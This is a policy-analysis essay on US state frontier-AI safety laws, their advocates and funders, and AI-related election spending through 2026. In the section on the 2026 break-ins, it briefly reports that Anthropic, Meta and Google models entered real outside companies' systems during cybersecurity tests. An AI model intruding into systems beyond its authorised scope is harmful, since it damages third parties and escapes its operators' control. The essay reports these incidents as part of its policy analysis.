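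Some better-known organizations had already made catastrophic risk a public issue. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several hundred experts signed it, including the heads of leading AI companies. The center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored California's first bill on frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by the former congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington on both catastrophic risk and present harms such as deepfakes.

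Most of these groups have staff and donors but no members who pay dues or elect the leaders. Encode also has student volunteers. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, comes closest to a membership organization. Its volunteers form local groups and protest outside AI companies' offices. They want an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems, which goes far beyond anything the state legislatures considered. ControlAI, based in London, has staff who brief legislators in person. It also asks the public to write to legislators, but the people who write do not run the organization. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules. Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI was a registered supporter of California's law.

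No safety organization has nearly as many members as AARP or even SAG-AFTRA, so none could credibly threaten to turn that many votes against a state legislator.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to have a shutdown method in place before training a model, barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire an independent auditor. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the rules.

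If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first offense and up to 30% for a repeat. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system made important decisions or handled sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener, however, that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

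Newsom then asked three experts to lead a study of how California should regulate frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it hard for opponents to dismiss the report as the work of the bill's supporters. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. It also drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. Frontier developers likewise know the most about their own models, and outsiders cannot judge a danger from evidence that only the company has seen.

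### How SB 53 grew and shrank

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much smaller at first. The April 2025 version covered only whistleblower protections and planning for CalCompute. The sponsors argued that a company's researchers would probably be the first to notice a serious danger, but their contracts might forbid reporting it. Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and in a nearly unregulated industry, dangerous conduct may be legal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) listed 16 supporters and received no timely opposition.

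The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 in May. That vote is weak evidence of support for regulating frontier models, because Wiener added the main disclosure duties only in July, after the experts had reported. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then added annual audits. Most of the concessions came in later amendments, the last on September 5.

| Subject | Bill during the summer of 2025 | Law as signed |
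|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Who is protected as a whistleblower | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Assessments of risk from models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
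| Loss of control that a company must report | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Size of a catastrophe | Over 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 50 people, or over $1 billion |

Only the last change made the bill stricter. Companies hire outside specialists to look for dangerous behavior in their models, and dropping contractors left those specialists with no protection under this law if they report what they find.

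The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to fix violations. They did not get this grace period, although companies in Colorado later won a similar one for automated decisions.

The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said in a joint statement that the law moved the state toward the principles in their report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

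One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small developer with a dangerous model is exempt from most of them. The business groups pointed this out, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the experts' report had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Since Newsom signed the bill anyway, he probably cared less about which companies it covered than about how much it burdened them. SB 1047 would have let the state penalize a company for releasing a dangerous model, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and follow them.

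### New York's rewrite

New York legislators passed a strong bill and later weakened it. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who has a degree in computer science and later ran for Congress, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version that passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required an independent audit every year.

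Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word. She reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act if legislators refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it the next year, as New York governors can do. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

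The sponsors lost the audits, the ban on dangerous releases and the whistleblower protections, and the maximum penalties fell by 90%, according to a comparison of the versions by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also lost a test that would have covered companies based on their spending on computing, including well-funded start-ups with little revenue (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025).

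They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. They also won a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which developers' fees will fund. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. That was fair on deadlines and repeat penalties, but New York's frontier law, unlike California's, no longer protects whistleblowers. The office may be the most important gain, because it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California.

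### Illinois and Connecticut

Brennen reports that a handful of states introduced similar bills in 2026, but only Illinois enacted one. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on July 6. The House had passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law takes effect in January 2027, and its annual independent audits begin a year later.

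NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audits as premature, because nobody had yet certified auditors or agreed on standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the delay gives auditors time to prepare and that the law itself will create demand for standards.

A bigger weakness is that the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own published plan. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release a risky model. A company can also write its plan so vaguely that there is little to audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a plan that says the company "may" ask outside experts for advice.

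Illinois's whistleblower protections differ less from California's than Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests. It also calls Illinois's protections stronger because large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously and must update them every month, but California's SB 53 already requires both.

The table follows five provisions from one bill to the next.

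| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, as first passed | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | Every year | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty: first violation, then repeats | 10%, then 30% of computing cost | $1 million each | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
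| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Connecticut legislators took only the whistleblower provision. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks and reasonably believe that the company is endangering the public (Davis Wright Tremaine (2026)). The provision defines a catastrophe as California does (Connecticut General Assembly (2026)). It was a small part of a 39-section bill that also covered companion chatbots, hiring software and social media, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill on May 27, 2026 (Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026)). Legislators who cared mainly about chatbots or hiring also voted for the frontier clause, so the bill's passage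 is weak evidence of support for that clause.

### What took the place of victims

The legislators behind these laws argued from forecasts. In New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Bores and Gounardes cited expert warnings about biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, but named nobody AI had hurt. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the Senate, said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs," according to Illinois Senate Democrats. Wiener and Bores fit Wilson's description of policy entrepreneurs, except that Wilson expected such people to exploit a scandal or crisis, and they had none on the scale of a catastrophe. Wiener's main contribution may have been persistence. After his 2024 bill failed, he returned three months later with one so modest that nobody opposed it, then expanded it after the governor's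 own experts reported.

Prominent scientists gave the campaign some of the credibility that a victim's testimony might have given it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that made modern AI possible, endorsed SB 53. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Their support was less decisive than a parent's account of a child's death because other eminent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, thought the fears were exaggerated.

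Former employees came closest to being identifiable victims. In 2024 it emerged that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign agreements not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the threat. He and another former employee, William Saunders, publicly supported SB 1047. The first version of SB 53 addressed almost exactly what had happened to them, and it passed the Senate with no votes against. But New York removed the whistleblower section from its own bill, so having such people to point to did not guarantee whistleblower protections.

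Support from some of the regulated companies probably mattered more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It told the Assembly committee that the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, including publishing safety plans and reports on new models. It also argued that without a law, competition might lead developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. By this reasoning, a company can benefit from a rule that also binds its rivals, even if it would not want to follow the rule alone. OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting the Illinois bill.

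David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening the public to capture its regulators. This charge usually means that a big company wants rules its small rivals cannot afford to follow. It fits SB 53 poorly because the law exempts small companies from most of its duties. The more serious worry is that companies accept only rules that require what they already do. In California and New York, the requirements that went furthest beyond existing practice were cut before the final text. The main exception is Illinois's audit requirement, which survived in a bill that two of the largest developers had endorsed.

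The laws also had fewer opponents than Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination. The registered critics of SB 53 were chambers of commerce, a market-research association and technology groups. Hospitals, banks, landlords and school districts had no reason to object to a duty that fell on a handful of AI companies.

### Did the 2026 break-ins change this?

By the summer of 2026, supporters could point to actual harm. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the dangers were not theoretical. He cited an "AI-inspired" mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. Then, between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta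 and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

These break-ins cannot explain any of the state laws described here, because the last of the four states to act, Illinois, did so more than three weeks before the first disclosure. They fit parts of Birkland's definition of a focusing event: they were sudden and revealed a danger of greater harm. Organized groups were also ready to use them. But the victims were companies, and no grieving family came forward. Most state legislatures had also finished their sessions, so the bills of 2027 will be a better test of the break-ins' influence.

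California's concessions limited what the state could learn from such incidents. The July version of SB 53 would have required companies to report a loss of control that damaged someone's property. The signed law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured, or in a few other cases, such as when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. A break-in that injures nobody therefore probably falls outside California's reporting rule, and the public depends on the company to disclose it.

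### Worry without votes

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. AP-NORC found similar results in a poll published in October, with 64% saying too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said too quickly in a YouGov poll (2026). Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in each.

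Many also want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. However, they may have been thinking of lost jobs, scams or chatbots. Neither this question nor the one about speed shows support for laws specifically on catastrophic risk.

Polls about AI and human survival get very different results depending on the wording. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The results are compatible because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely.

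Jain's survey also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, leaving about 2% who thought it likely and named AI. So only about 7% of the people who expected extinction made AI a top issue, hardly more than the 6% of all voters. Because these figures are rounded, the true share could be a few points higher or lower. People who expect a catastrophe do not seem to vote on it much more than anyone else. The title of Jain's piece is still too harsh, since a voter can care about AI and put the cost of living and health care first.

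Public opinion probably made these laws safe to vote for, which would help explain the wide margins in both parties in Illinois. It does little to explain what the laws contain. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast is unlikely to know whether New York's law kept its audit requirement, and no organization could have mobilized many such voters against Hochul for dropping it.

### Do the two camps compete?

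Some researchers and civil-rights advocates have argued since at least 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already hurting. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the 2021 large language model paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* replied that the letter left out harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They were concerned partly because attention is limited, and partly because stories about a future machine escaping human control can make the companies selling today's products seem less accountable.

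In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern for most participants.

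This is good evidence that the public does not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two kinds of risk. But the experiments measured people's opinions shortly after they read a few headlines. They did not test whether a legislator who has spent months on a frontier bill has less time for one on hiring software, or whether a foundation that funds one cause gives less to the other.

The list of SB 53's supporters suggests that the two camps can work together. It grew from 16 entries in April 2025 to 56 in September, although three of the 56 are versions of Encode's name. AI-safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute appear beside the state labor federation, the service employees' union SEIU California and an iron workers' council. Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action and Mothers Against Media Addiction also signed on. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who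 wrote the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed that autumn, presented SB 53 on the Assembly floor.

Several supporters had their own reasons to back the bill. The law gives labor representatives three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan CalCompute, and the University of California, another supporter, is the preferred host. Signing a letter of support also takes little effort, and the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the final amendments. The list is therefore better evidence that these organizations did not see the bill as a threat than that they worked hard for it.

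Newsom's decisions in 2025 support the same conclusion. He signed SB 53 and Padilla's chatbot bill within weeks of each other. When he vetoed Bauer-Kahan's bill and the first "No Robo Bosses Act," he objected to their breadth and did not argue that the state had already done enough about AI.

Still, the help seems to have gone mostly to the safety organizations. Unions and children's groups endorsed a law on catastrophic risk, but the major civil-rights organizations that had worked on algorithmic discrimination were not among its listed supporters. No safety organization registered a lobbyist in support of Colorado's 2024 act, even though it had far more opponents.

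## How much did money decide?

The organizations that campaigned for frontier safety laws have few members and rely mostly on donations. The largest donor in their field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million in commitments to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects over $1 billion in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, gives smaller sums, which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grant by grant. The Future of Life Institute depends less on yearly fundraising because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens in 2021 then worth about $665 million.

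Older foundations pay for much of the work on present harms. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a pledge of $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. These foundations also make other AI grants, so the real gap is smaller.

AARP and the unions already had large budgets when AI became an issue, but they spend most of that money on other things.

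| Source of money | Amount | Document | What goes to AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Its own announcement | Not separated from technical research, security and training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million in 2025; $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026 | Grant database | About a tenth to four groups that campaign on American AI law |
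| Future of Life Institute | About $665 million in one gift, 2021 | Its financial disclosures | Part; it also funds research and public campaigns |
| Humanity AI (Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and seven others) | $500 million over five years from 2025 | Joint pledge | Part; the pledge also covers education and culture |
| AARP | Over $1 billion a year | Financial statements | A small part |
| SAG-AFTRA | Over $100 million a year | Tax and labor filings | A small part; bargaining and contract enforcement cost more |
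| Common Sense Media | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Tax filings | Part; it also reviews media and writes school lessons |

### How little of it reaches a legislature

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new technical research organization. Grants for campaigns are far smaller. The list for Tallinn's 2025 round shows $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, a total of $3.3 million. These figures exclude a $520,000 advance that the Secure AI Project had already received. Encode and the Secure AI Project were two of the three sponsors of California's SB 53.

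Tax law helps keep the two kinds of spending apart. An American private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, although it may give general support to a charity that lobbies. Under the formula many charities choose, one with a $2 million budget may spend $250,000 a year on lobbying, and none may spend more than $1 million. Charities therefore can't simply redirect a billion dollars of research grants to lobbying. Groups that want to lobby more set up a separate "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Donors to these organizations get no tax deduction.

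Companies have no such limit. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). That averages nearly $13 million per company, about 15 times the average grant to the four campaign groups. According to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*, six technology companies employed 307 federal lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

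This comparison exaggerates the imbalance. It counts grants from only one donor, while the companies' lobbying also covers taxes, antitrust and chip exports. The lobbying figures are also federal, but the laws came from the states. One AI company, Anthropic, sided with the safety groups, and it spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's $1.02 million. Still, the safety groups won a law in California with budgets that were very small by the standards of a large technology company, so they probably did not win by outspending anyone.

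### Patrons and dues

Patrons can move quickly. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and the organization approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. A union starting something new on that scale would normally need approval from elected officers and a place in its budget.

But a patron can leave just as quickly, as Walker's example of the United Auto Workers and its student grantees showed. A group that gets 60% of its income from one donor must lay off much of its staff if that donor loses interest, while SAG-AFTRA would lose almost no income if one of its 160,000 members quit. Organizations close to AI safety have already lost funding this way. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped funding several subjects, including work on whether AI systems might be sentient.

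Both large safety funders have tried to make AI groups less dependent on them. Tallinn made about $9.7 million of his 2025 round, or 28%, conditional on recipients raising money from other people. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That figure covers all its causes, including global health, so it doesn't show how far the AI groups' funding has broadened.

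Dues also give members some control. Actors vote on their contracts and can replace their leaders, whereas the people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe have no vote at Encode or the Secure AI Project. But dues don't guarantee a steady income or independence from companies. SAG-AFTRA collects a percentage of its members' earnings, so its revenue falls during a long strike. Most of AARP's income comes from royalties on insurance and other products that companies sell under its name, and critics have long called this a conflict of interest. Common Sense Media had partnered with OpenAI for two years before the two proposed a ballot measure together.

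### The charge that donors bought influence

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy supported, had placed them. Critics feared that the fellows would lead Congress to focus on speculative dangers and to favor licensing rules that would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

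The donors had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

Horizon replied that it does not tell fellows which policies to support, and that the offices where fellows work choose and supervise them. Moskovitz has said that he moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. If so, he would no longer profit from it personally, although a more valuable Anthropic could still leave more money for the causes he supports.

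In a second report that December, Politico said that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. RAND, a research organization, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. It confirmed that it had helped and said that its purpose was to share expertise with policymakers.

These reports are good evidence that the donors' money bought access in Washington, but much weaker evidence that it bought law. President Trump revoked Biden's order less than 15 months after it was signed, and Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. A fellow in a U.S. Senate office also has little influence over what legislators in Sacramento or Springfield decide.

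Tallinn's grants are more relevant to the state laws, because he funded two of SB 53's sponsors and Anthropic endorsed the bill. But one of them, Encode, also co-sponsored SB 1047, whose enforcement provisions Anthropic wanted to weaken, which suggests that the groups did not exist to serve Anthropic. Both groups also supported stricter versions of later bills than the companies wanted.

In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and asked about the group's funding. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk did not fund the group and that OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics. OpenAI said it wanted to know why Encode had sided with Musk in the case.

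Tallinn's 2025 list also includes $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes the news site Transformer. Transformer therefore shares a funder with the groups it covers, which could reasonably worry critics, but it did break an awkward story about the safety side's election money.

### What Anthropic's $40 million could pay for

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) led by the former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Anthropic (2026) announced the gift and listed the policies it hoped to promote: transparency about frontier models, export controls on AI chips, rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and opposition to preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The company said these policies were not for its own benefit, since they would bring it more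 scrutiny. That argument is fair for transparency rules but less convincing for export controls, which make it harder for Anthropic's Chinese competitors to buy chips.

Anthropic barred Public First from using its $20 million gift to influence federal elections, but neither of them said so until a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. The press had taken the gift for campaign money, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) is a typical headline. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* points out that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First, since politicians who thought a rich company backed it had less reason to fear the other side.

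Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. This time it stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate (Anthropic, 2026).

Despite the restriction, Anthropic's gifts probably help the group's election work. When Anthropic pays for advertisements about AI policy, the group can spend more of other donors' money on candidates. The gifts also raise the amount that the group can spend on elections under tax rules. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that such work must stay below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within that limit. Public education can also be hard to distinguish from election work. The group ran advertisements that praised Representative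 Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and asked voters to urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." These advertisements do not necessarily count as election activity, because they do not tell anyone how to vote.

Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At most a quarter came from Anthropic, but the nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so the public cannot tell who gave most of the rest. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million in the second quarter to a super PAC that supports Democrats. A sister committee raised another $3.4 million, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

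### Leading the Future and Meta

Public First was a response to Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national standard. Leading the Future spends on Democrats through Think Big and on Republicans through American Mission. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The known election money on both sides came mostly from people connected with the companies rather than from the companies themselves, so headlines about a war between OpenAI and Anthropic are imprecise.

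The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both favor some protections for children online, and that Carson accepts that preemption could follow a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act after Governor Hochul weakened it, but opposed Alex Bores, who co-wrote the law, largely because he had wanted the stronger version.

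Meta put its own money into committees that work mostly on state elections. It has given at least four of them more than $65 million in total, The Reform Compass reports. When Meta announced one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, a company vice president complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations," according to Quartz.

Published fundraising totals vary widely. Leading the Future and its affiliates said by April 2026 that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but federal filings two months later showed a little over $75 million for the super PAC itself. The difference is probably made up of unpaid pledges and money held by affiliates. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), from the campaign group Tech Oversight, covers 17 committees, including Meta's, and puts their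 total at $237 million by June 12.

Money raised is a poor guide to money spent. The groups that favor regulation had less money than those that oppose it, but by late June they had spent more on the 2026 elections, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million, according to figures from Transformer in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Most of the pro-regulation groups' spending was on one candidate.

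### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, in October 2025. The next month, Leading the Future promised to defeat him. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. On June 23, 2026, he finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember.

Reported spending on this race ranges from $21 million to more than $40 million, mostly because the totals include different groups.

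| Who counted | Groups included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* | Leading the Future and Public First | $21.3 million |
| WYSU | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | Over $23 million |
| Rogelberg | Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs | $27 million |
| WYSU | All AI and technology groups | Over $29 million |
| Sataua | All outside money, whatever the subject | Over $40 million |

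Spending of $3.3 million on Bores by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC explains some of the gap between the second and third rows. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help Lasher, which probably explains most of the gap between the last two rows. Estimates of Public First's share also differ. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts it at roughly $12 million of the more than $18 million spent for Bores. Bores lost even though his supporters in the AI fight outspent his opponents by about two to one, whichever figures are used.

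Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Lasher is no friendlier to the AI industry than Bores. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he also supports a moratorium on building data centers, which Bores does not support. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you." Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as its head of strategic futures, wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

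It is unclear whether the attacks helped Bores. Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). But Calvin's group, Encode, wanted the attacks to look like a mistake, and Bores also had at least $18 million of supportive advertising, which would have raised an unknown candidate's standing without any attacks. It is also hard to attribute his loss to the $8 million, because observers had expected Lasher to win and Bloomberg gave more to help Lasher than everything Leading the Future spent.

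### November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, Sataua reports, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That averages nearly $1.2 million per seat, but more than a quarter of the money went to the Bores race. The $250 million in the title of White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) also includes some $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

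Both networks had excellent records before November, but most of their candidates were already favorites. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. A committee that backs 25 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning should expect about 24 winners even if its money changes nothing. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

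After the Bores primary, the AI networks mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The table lists several seats where they took a side in the primary or the general election.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and a pro-data-center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
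| Montana, 1st district | American Mission: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Think Big: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
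| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Public First called election night a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but Public First's own record in these races was mixed. The simplest explanation for most of the results is that Democrats had a good year. They won control of Congress (Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most of the Republicans in close races lost, regardless of which network supported them.

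AI did matter to voters in the form of data centers. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline," and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. But voters may oppose data centers because they are large and could raise electricity bills, so these results don't necessarily show support for safety audits of frontier models.

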